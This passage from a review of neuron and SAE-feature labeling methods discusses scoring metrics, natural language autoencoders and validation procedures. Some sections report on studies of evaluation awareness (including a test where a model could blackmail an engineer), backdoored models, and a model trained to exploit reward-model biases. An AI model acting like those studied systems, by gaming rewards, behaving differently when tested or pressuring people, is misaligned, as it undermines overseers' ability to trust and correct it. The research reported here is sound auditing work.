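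The features with negligible effects might still have been real reasoning features, so the team had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of them. For each feature, Gemini proposed a description of what it detected, then wrote text without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

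Gemini judged none of the 248 features to be genuine reasoning features, and was highly confident in 236 of those judgments. Many features responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", whether or not any reasoning followed. This is good evidence against the label "reasoning", but the test is extremely demanding. It would be useful to run it on a feature whose label nobody doubts, such as one for French text, to see whether ten rounds of deliberate attempts could discredit that label too.

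The team also increased the activation of three of the features to test whether the model would reason better. On GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but the largest drop is well beyond minimal. Each question has four options, so 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The drop is therefore little evidence about whether the feature was involved in reasoning.

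### Why an SAE might keep the word and lose the concept

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. A common way to keep the number of active features in an SAE small is to penalize the total size of the activations. Suppose that the features' directions are at right angles, and let $h_j$ be how far the residual stream points along direction $j$. The best activations $z_j$ are those that minimize

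$$\sum_j (h_j-z_j)^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution moves every $h_j$ toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that.

Now suppose that written reasoning adds two components of length 2 to the residual stream. One is in a single direction, for the word "wait". The other represents the reasoning itself, which takes many forms, so it is spread over 100 directions with 0.2 in each (the length is $\sqrt{100\times0.2^2}=2$). If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty reduces each activation by 0.5, to a minimum of zero. The activation for "wait" is then 1.5, and all the others are zero. The SAE loses the reasoning component completely, although it was as strong as the component for the word.

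If the reasoning had been spread over only four directions, each would have started at 1 and kept 0.5, so half its length would have remained. Ma and colleagues prove that the amount recovered falls exponentially as a concept is spread over more directions.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is part of what the experiments are meant to test. Ma and colleagues say that their model is deliberately simplified and that their results don't rule out reasoning that is distributed over many features. If it is, labeling features one at a time would never reveal it, because each feature's contribution would be small and look like noise, and only the combination would have a clear meaning.

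### Neurons that beat a keyword search

A study of neurons had more favorable results. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models could detect harmful text without training on labeled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their examples, labels and J-lens lists.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for texts similar to a description. Keyword search misses harmful requests that use unexpected words, so the neurons evidently respond to more than a few characteristic words. Classifiers trained on labeled examples usually did better still, which is unsurprising because they can combine evidence from many units that have no readable labels.

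However, harmfulness is often visible in a text, but the intent of the model that reads or writes the text may not be. A neuron that detects requests for malware would fire whether the model was about to help the user, refuse or report them. We therefore can't infer from its success as a detector whether a similar neuron could be found for harmful intent.

Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had finetuned to have hidden behaviors, such as backdoors (responses that only a secret trigger sets off). They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to build auditing methods that helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. This approach has an advantage for concepts without a characteristic word because the search starts from what finetuning changed in the model. But it requires access to the original model, and someone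 still has to describe the neurons that changed.

### Descriptions in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the list of tokens with a few paragraphs of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model. The *verbalizer* receives the residual stream at one token and writes a description. The *reconstructor* tries to recover the original vector from this description alone. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language introduction to the method, the reconstructor is included because nobody knows what a vector really encodes and so can't grade a description directly.

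Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many pieces of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the residual stream at the text's last token, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new vectors and receives a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor recovers them. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from its earlier style.

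If $h$ is the original vector and $\hat h$ the reconstruction, the second stage minimizes the average of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

The team reports the result as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average vector and 1 if it is always exact. The share was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

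This formula doesn't refer to the meaning of the description. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) when a model suspects a test and (0, 1) when it doesn't. A verbalizer could write "The model suspects a test" for (1, 0) and "The model sees an ordinary request" for (0, 1), and the reconstructor could learn to turn each sentence back into the right vector. If both learned to swap the two sentences, the reconstruction would still be perfect, but every description would be false.

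In practice, the first stage of training gives words roughly their normal meaning, and the penalty helps preserve it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

But a description can be readable and still contain false claims. In one example, the verbalizer's description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Evidently a false detail does little harm to reconstruction if the topic is right. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby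 tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

Researchers can check these claims against the text, but not a claim like "the model suspects a test", which is the kind they most want to use.

### Can NLAs detect awareness of being tested?

The team looked for indirect evidence instead. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the residual stream at each one. They counted a response as aware if any of its descriptions indicated that the model was being evaluated. Grading was tricky, since a description might mention an exam format only because the question looked like an exam question. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%.

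The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, which served as a baseline. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which shows that talk of testing can be mistaken for awareness of being tested. The flag rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it might be in a test. When the team rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

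A realistic prompt also contains fewer signs of a test, so the verbalizer could have been detecting those signs regardless of how the model interpreted them. Steering addresses this objection better because the prompt stays the same. The team pushed the model's residual stream toward or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations in the main experiment. This shows that the NLA can read the direction, but not that the model reaches the same state on its own whenever the NLA reports it.

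The percentages mean little on their own, because sampling more tokens would raise them. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright, because few of the 50 sampled tokens were near the statement.

Describing activations in sentences doesn't always work better than describing them with tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that emits a marker, which gives researchers something observable to predict. When the study used Anthropic's way of reading the J-lens, the median score across four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above chance (0.5). An extended word list raised the median to 0.717. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the longer list scored 0.821. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations,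 scored only 0.562. Awareness of a test may have no single characteristic word, but in this case a large enough group of words was fairly informative.

### Lies, plans and a concept that SAEs missed

Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where researchers could check them with other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. A keyword search of the descriptions might have suggested a planned lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and merely registered the discrepancy. A separate analysis of SAE features supported their conclusion that it had calculated the answer early.

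The descriptions can also reveal planning at tokens that look uninformative. At the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit references in the description to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the residual stream. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This case was relatively easy because the plan was for a particular word, whereas a plan to mislead someone might have no word that a researcher could replace.

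In one audit, agents examined a Claude Haiku 3.5 model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model (the system that scores responses during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. SAEs gave the agents features for individual biases, including this one, but not for the more abstract idea that connected them. NLA descriptions sometimes identified the behavior as an instance of known reward-model bias, and agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the model's training data.

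However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the biases. It might have used that learning to produce the explanation after detecting chocolate, even if the vector contained nothing else. This matters a great deal for determining what one vector represents, though it may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. The result also varied by layer, with NLAs trained on later layers naming specific biases but not the general concept.

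### Labels built from NLA descriptions

An NLA describes the whole residual stream at a token, whereas a label is supposed to describe one unit. One proposal uses NLAs to label individual SAE features. It takes a feature's top activating examples and cuts each one off at its most active token. The NLA describes the residual stream at that token, and another language model writes a label for what the descriptions have in common. Neuronpedia has tried a shortcut, which it calls "super unscientific", that gives the verbalizer the feature's own direction in place of a residual stream vector.

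In a trial on 40 features from Gemma 3 27B, labels from the longer procedure did about as well as ordinary input-based labels, but both were close to chance at predicting which other texts would activate a feature. For one feature, the ordinary label was about the online marketplace Redbubble, while the NLA-based label described guides to selling products online. The broader label also covered the fourth example, which seemed to come from a honey shop. Neither label fit the seventh example, a software release note, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit.

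The procedure still relies on top activating examples, so it inherits their bias toward the strongest activations. It also cannot separate the feature from everything else in the residual stream at the same token. Many of the new labels described form, such as "truncated phrases requiring completion". These labels may reflect the method more than the features, since the procedure had cut off every example in the middle of the text.

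## How can a misleading label still get a high score?

Many of the misleading labels described so far would pass the most obvious test, which checks whether the label fits the examples that activate the unit most. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng explain the problem with an invented neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU) of four possible labels. IoU is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

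| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Of the three measures, only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than all the other labels.

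A researcher who shows people the top examples and asks how many fit the label is measuring only recall. The raters would never see the bear, so they would approve "animal" every time. They would also have to approve "photograph". The crowd workers who named units in image models in 2014 provided this kind of evidence.

### Two tests for a scoring method

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng collected 18 metrics for scoring a label. These cover the methods of 19 earlier studies, along with some standard statistics that nobody had used for this purpose. The team then tested each metric by damaging a correct label in two ways:

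- In the missing labels test, they take the inputs that fit the label and unmark a random half of them, which makes the label too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they mark random other inputs as fitting until the total has doubled, which makes the label too broad.

The score should fall both times. The drop can be as small as a thousandth of the metric's range, but it must occur for more than 90% of units in both versions of the tests. One version uses real units from vision and language models, and the other uses simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows the share of real units whose score fell for 11 of the 18 metrics.

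| Metric | Label too narrow | Label too broad | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | no |
| Correlation, top and random examples | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
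| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for inputs that activate the unit and one for inputs that don't. Inverse AUC is the probability that an input that fits the label activates the unit more than an input that doesn't. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and AUPRC summarizes how precision changes as recall rises. Of the 18 metrics, only the five marked "yes" clearly passed.

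Most of the failures occur because units fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of a million tokens, and an overly broad label covers those 100 and 100 others. Half of the label's predicted firings are wrong, so its IoU is 0.5. But its accuracy is 99.99%, because it is right about nearly all the tokens on which the neuron is silent. A label that matched no tokens would have the same accuracy. The broad label's balanced accuracy is also misleadingly high, at 99.995%.

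Correlation passes the tests on a uniform sample but fails when half the test examples are the neuron's top activating ones and half are random. If the test set contains the neuron's 25 strongest tokens and 25 random ones, there is about one chance in 400 that it includes any of the 100 tokens the broad label wrongly covers. Otherwise, the broad label gets the same score as the perfect one. Sampling this way is tempting because a small uniform sample would probably contain no tokens that make the neuron fire.

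The team also tested the metrics on units whose function they already knew, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one category. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores near 0. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88. On top and random examples, it fell to 0.66, slightly below recall at 0.67, which made it one of the worst metrics.

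Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Real labels don't go wrong by covering random extra inputs, but using real broader categories instead gave essentially the same results. A more serious limit is that every metric depends on the dataset, so even the best one might give a high score to the label "song titles" for BERT's neuron 221.

### Tests with the opposite bias

Kopf and colleagues tested PRISM's labels on texts that a language model had written to fit them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a similar input test. Such tests favor labels that are too narrow. For the pets neuron, texts written for the label "dog" would reliably activate the neuron and most random texts would not, so "dog" could score as well as "pet".

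Oikarinen, Yan and Weng trace this to the tests treating every random text as not fitting the label, although some may well fit it. Those texts would lower a correct label's score on metrics such as IoU, so researchers usually choose a metric like inverse AUC, which the texts affect little. But such a metric is also insensitive to whether the label covers all of the unit's firings. A label for just one of a polysemantic neuron's patterns could therefore get a high score.

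### Auditing OpenAI's best labels

OpenAI's simulation score measures how well GPT-4 can predict a neuron's activations from its label. OpenAI calculated it from ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. This sampling fails the extra labels test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the highest-scoring labels. They drew 300 neurons at random from the GPT-2 XL neurons with a score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, more than OpenAI's post reported.

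The team measured precision and recall on separate sets of sentences:

1. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence around each. The team checked how many of these activated the neuron.
2. For recall, the team searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fitted the label.

Any activation above zero counted as firing. The team checked the data by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

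The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. The neurons therefore stayed silent on over a third of the phrases their labels covered, and half of what activated them didn't fit the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.64\times0.50}{0.64+0.50}\approx0.56$$

Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so OpenAI's labels do contain information about the neurons. But the labels tested were the best-scoring 0.6% of OpenAI's labels.

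Within this group, the correlation between the simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so a researcher could not have used the score to pick out the more accurate labels. The score could still be useful for the other 99.4%, because all 300 labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is usually weaker than it would be over the whole range.

The low recall is also partly due to how recall was defined. OpenAI said a score above 0.8 means that a label accounts for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behavior, whereas Huang and colleagues counted the weakest firing as much as the strongest. By their definition, the invented chess neuron from an earlier section would have a recall of 5%, even though "chess" describes its strongest activations perfectly. The precision errors are harder to explain this way, because a neuron passed if it fired even slightly on any token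 of the phrase.

### Why the score missed the errors

Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". In the audit, about half the sentences written for the label would contain "2001", so its precision would be 0.50. In OpenAI's test, the five top excerpts all contain "2000", as the label predicts. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears somewhere in the test set. If $p$ is the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

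$$1-(1-p)^5\approx5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the scored excerpts include it is 0.5%. If they don't, the label can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' calculation probably overstates the problem for this pair of years. A text that mentions 2000 often mentions 2001 as well, so the top excerpts might reveal the mistake. The calculation works better for a label like "days of the week" on a neuron that fires only in certain contexts.

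One of the 300 neurons had that label. It also fired consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the label wrongly predicted that it would fire on days that didn't follow "on", as in "Thursday is usually reserved for". Many of the top examples may have contained phrases like "on Wednesday". If so, the labeler described the day and left out the "on".

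Another neuron had a label about small or minor changes. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations were distributed similarly for both kinds of adjective, so "size of a change" would have been a better label. In a check of 100 labels with recall errors, at least six neurons fired on the opposite of what the label described, including one labeled "below" that fired on "above". Most recall errors, however, involved text that was unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of its own, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

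The wording of a label can also make it hard to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Others name a general category and then a specific one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If that neuron doesn't activate on question marks, the label is correct only if it is read as meaning periods alone. Labels about the form of words, which leave less room for interpretation, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

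A neuron might also need more context than one short sentence provides. GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences in the precision test, and they weren't the kind of text GPT-2 XL was trained on. A neuron that fires on "return" in a long Go file might not fire on it in a single invented line. Some of the apparent errors of precision may therefore have occurred because the test didn't recreate the conditions the neuron needs. A label that left out those conditions would still be flawed, but the neuron would be less erratic than the figures suggest.

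### Swapping activations between prompts

Precision and recall concern only when a neuron fires. To find out whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest, Huang and colleagues used an *interchange intervention*, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. Suppose a neuron's label is "years". The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
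2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. See which year the model gives.

If the neuron carries the year from the prompt to the answer, the model should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron isn't carrying the year, at least not by itself. The team measures the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the first prompt's answer.

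The team applied this to groups of neurons with similar labels, such as numbers, verbs, locations and people's names. The groups covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, or 27%. For each group, the team used two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do without error. One of the number tasks was to convert miles to kilometers, and one of the location tasks was to name a country's capital. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts.

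For each task, the team ranked neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. One ranking was random, one used the scores of the labels for the concept, and one used how strongly each neuron's activation was associated with the relevant tokens in the test prompts. Swapping the neurons ranked by association had by far the largest effect. Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better than random only for numbers, where their effect was still much smaller than that of neurons ranked by association.

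The third ranking had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, while the labels came from general text. Still, it shows that some neurons did have a causal role that the labels could have identified. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the strongest association accounted for 80% of the effect. Someone who used OpenAI's labels to choose which neurons to change when editing what GPT-2 XL does with locations would have done about as well choosing at random.

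Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. This is weaker evidence against individual neurons than it may appear, because a layer of GPT-2 XL has thousands of neurons and only a complete change of answer counted as an effect. A neuron that supplied 2% of the information about the year would have no measured effect, even if "years" described its role well. Measuring the rise in the probability of "2001" would have been more sensitive.

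In another of the team's tests, the labels were little help in choosing groups of neurons. A simple classifier combined the activations of several neurons to predict whether a text fitted a label. With the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to the one being tested, F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. The gap was much larger with a single neuron, at 0.60 against 0.29.

The audit covers one model from 2019 and one set of labels from 2023, and Huang and colleagues caution that neurons in newer architectures may behave differently. Labeling methods have also changed. For example, the agents that wrote descriptions for Goodfire's atlas could experiment on a neuron first, unlike GPT-4. But the simulation score can miss the same kinds of errors in a model of any age if the examples on which a neuron should not activate are a small random sample.

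### The score that most labels get now

Many researchers have since replaced simulation with a score that takes less compute, often called AutoInterp. A language model reads the label and some new texts, then predicts whether the unit fires on each text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of these predictions that are correct, so guessing gets about 0.5 if half the texts activate the unit.

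The test set usually contains equal numbers of texts that activate the neuron and texts that don't. The score is then roughly balanced accuracy, which failed the extra labels test. For the neuron that fires only on "2000", a set of ten active texts and ten random silent ones would contain "2000" ten times and "2001" probably not at all, so the label "2000 and 2001" would again score 1. EleutherAI, which built widely used scoring software, acknowledges that such scores are biased toward recall and that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. The bias gets worse as features become rarer and more specific.

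Researchers still use this design. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) tests a model that limits how many of its neurons can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini labeled 100 random neurons and was then tested on ten active and ten silent examples for each. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.565 for a much narrower one. The ordinary neurons' labels were little better than guesses. The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it could come from the test. If a neuron fires on only a few kinds of text, random silent examples have little in common with its active ones, and even a loose label separates the two. A neuron that fires on half of all text needs a much more exact label to get the same score.

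### Good scores for a model that has learned nothing

A stricter check on a scoring method is to apply it to a network in which there should be little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on scrambled versions of the same models. They compared five kinds of model:

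- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, with the same average and spread as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained vectors for each token left in place
- a control, in which the weights were trained but each token received a new random vector every time it appeared

For each SAE, Llama-3.1-70B wrote labels for 100 random features. The same model then received texts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score was the probability that a correctly marked text ranked above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would again give 0.5.

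In the largest model, the results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Smaller models showed a mostly similar pattern, although the random versions scored further below the trained ones in the smallest model. A second scoring method, in which Llama predicted which texts would activate the feature, gave similar results, as did several measures of how accurately the SAE reconstructed the activations. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the labels describe anything the model learned.

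### Features that respond to one word

Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the version that had never been trained, one feature's top examples all contained the word "papers", and its label described uses of that word. Such a label is easy to write and score, and it may be correct, but the feature indicates only that the word was in the text.

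To measure this, they computed a feature's entropy over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Entropy is 0 when all the activation is on one token and 3 when it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later features depended less on particular words. In the random models, it stayed low. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and a high score. These features fired on many different words, but the words had something in common that a label could capture.

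A random network can produce word detectors because its weights are fixed, even though they are meaningless. Suppose the vector for "small" is $e$ and the first layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. The result is $We$ every time "small" appears, so the word still has its own direction, which an SAE can find. In the control, $e$ was different every time, so the word had no consistent direction. The real networks do more than one multiplication, and the team's experiments with small artificial networks suggested that random layers might even make this structure clearer. The team did not determine how much of the effect comes from the text and how much from the network.

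A word detector can also get a label that makes it seem more sophisticated than it is. One feature, from a model with trained token vectors but random layers, was labeled "Adjectives describing size", along with nouns for things described by size. In all three examples that Heap and colleagues published, the active token was "small". If the feature responds only to that word, the label is far too broad. But few random tokens are other adjectives of size, so this error would rarely lower the label's score. Someone browsing the labels would conclude that the model had learned the concept of size.

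Commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly blamed the scoring rather than the SAEs. One said that Anthropic had tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Many of the features responded to a single token, and Anthropic couldn't find sensible interpretations for the others. The commenter thought an SAE would never find some features in an untrained network, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

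These replies are compatible with the study. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and their own entropy results differ between trained and random models. They tested only the Pythia family, with one language model writing the labels. But someone looking up a single feature still can't tell from the published score whether it detects a concept or a word.

### Partly random features in a trained model

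In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. In one version, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The average AutoInterp score for 200 of its features from Gemma-2-2B was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Labels in the partly random SAEs included "terms related to measurements and quantities".

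This result sounds more damaging than it is. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves a lot of freedom. If $r$ is the random starting direction, the feature's direction can be

$$0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, so training could still give the feature a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. The encoder was also free to learn when the feature should fire, which is what an input-based label describes.

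For labels, the more relevant comparison is the SAE with a random encoder, in which only the firing threshold and the decoder were trained. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is clearly worse than an ordinary SAE, so the score does depend on whether a feature's firing pattern was learned. But a researcher who treated a score above 0.7 as proof of a meaningful feature would still accept that 30%, much as annotators found patterns in random directions in BERT.

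Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. Other measures of SAE quality have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, partly by repeating measurements on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two metrics were unfit for use, and the others were noisier than researchers had supposed.

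## What should a label have to pass before anyone relies on it?

Since each scoring method misses some kind of error, a label that matters needs several different tests. Researchers have occasionally tested a single unit this thoroughly, such as the curve detectors in an image model in 2020 and a feature for Arabic script in a small language model in 2023. Both teams chose a concept that a computer can draw or recognize, so they could run tests that would be much harder for a concept like deception.

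### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a family of neurons in the image model InceptionV1, each of which seemed to detect curves at a particular angle. Many researchers doubted that neurons could have such clear meanings, so the team offered seven arguments:

1. When they adjusted an image to make a neuron's activation as high as possible, the result was reliably a curve.
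2. Photographs that activated the neuron strongly contained curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it moderately contained flatter or misaligned ones.
3. The neuron fired on drawings of curves near that angle, but not strongly on straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started.
5. The weights leading into the neuron formed a recognizable procedure for detecting curves.
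6. Later neurons that used its output detected circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.
7. When they set the weights of an artificial copy by hand to follow the same procedure, it behaved much like the original. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, later published a reconstruction of this kind.

The drawings were important because photographs alone can suggest the wrong label. According to *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, many of the photographs that most activate one of these neurons show clocks, so a researcher who saw only the top examples might have labeled it "clocks". Simple drawings of curves without clocks raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

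Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images into groups, such as curves, imperfect curves and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each image activated this neuron. The images came in equal numbers from each part of the activation range. The strongest activations were almost all on curves, but the neuron also fired on many images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation.

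The article attributes the rest mainly to labeling error, because a visualization of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves in many of these images. That may be right, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) questioned the reliability of such visualizations in *Don't trust your eyes*. Having a second person sort the same images blind would have provided better evidence. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a rare second kind of image might still activate the neurons.

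### Five claims about Arabic script

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They split the statement "this feature represents Arabic script" into five claims and tested each separately.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on little else | Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those on which the feature fired |
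| It fires on most Arabic script | Its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic score for Arabic script, over 40 million tokens |
| It affects the output as expected | Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and fixing it at its maximum changed what the model wrote after a list of numbers |
| It isn't simply a neuron | The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages |
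| Other models have it too | A model trained from a different random start had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's |

The 81% figure is an average over very different activation levels. When the feature was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. The feature also did not activate on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a different Arabic-script feature did. Someone who monitored only the first feature would miss those tokens.

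The evidence from the second model is weaker than it looks, because both models learned from the same text and Heap and colleagues later found that even random networks have features for particular words. The output tests are more convincing because they connect the feature to what the model does. They were also easier here than in a larger model, since this model has no later layers and a feature's effect on the output is therefore nearly proportional to its activation.

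Bricken and colleagues say they picked features that were easy to test. A program can identify Arabic script from its characters, but there is no comparable rule for recognizing text about fantasy games.

### A procedure in seven steps

Most of these tests would work for other units too. Together with the remedies for the errors described in earlier sections, they form a procedure that anyone could follow. Suppose a company's customer-service model has a neuron whose top examples suggest the label "threats of legal action".

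1. Test the label on text that played no part in writing it, from several sources. The neuron might fire on threats in emails but on something else in chat logs. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed the need for this step with BERT's neuron 221.
2. Sample texts from the whole activation range, including texts on which the neuron is silent, as *Curve Detectors* did. This catches labels that describe only the strongest activations.
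3. Try near misses. A customer might ask how small claims courts work, or threaten to leave a bad review. Another might write "You'll be explaining this to a judge", which is a threat with little legal vocabulary. Olah and colleagues used straight lines and corners in this way, and Liga and colleagues used pairs of phrases that differed in a few tokens. This step catches labels that are too broad and neurons that detect a word.
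4. Write new inputs from the label alone. *COSY* (2024) does this for image models by generating pictures from a label and comparing the neuron's activations on them with those on control images. Huang and colleagues did it with sentences. A label that is too vague or too broad will produce inputs that don't activate the unit.
5. Steer the neuron and see whether the output changes in the way the label implies. Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic-script feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned it into a test with a judge. It catches labels that are right about a unit's inputs but not its effects.
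6. Intervene while the model performs a task that requires the concept, such as deciding whether to pass a complaint to the legal department. Switch the neuron off, or swap in its activation from another email, as in the interchange interventions of Huang and colleagues. Steering can force an activation to a level it never normally reaches, so it doesn't show that the model relies on the neuron in ordinary use.
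7. Repeat the tests with random directions, with labels borrowed from other neurons and with an untrained model. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the first of these controls, and Heap and colleagues used the last. If the controls do as well as the neuron, the tests were too easy.

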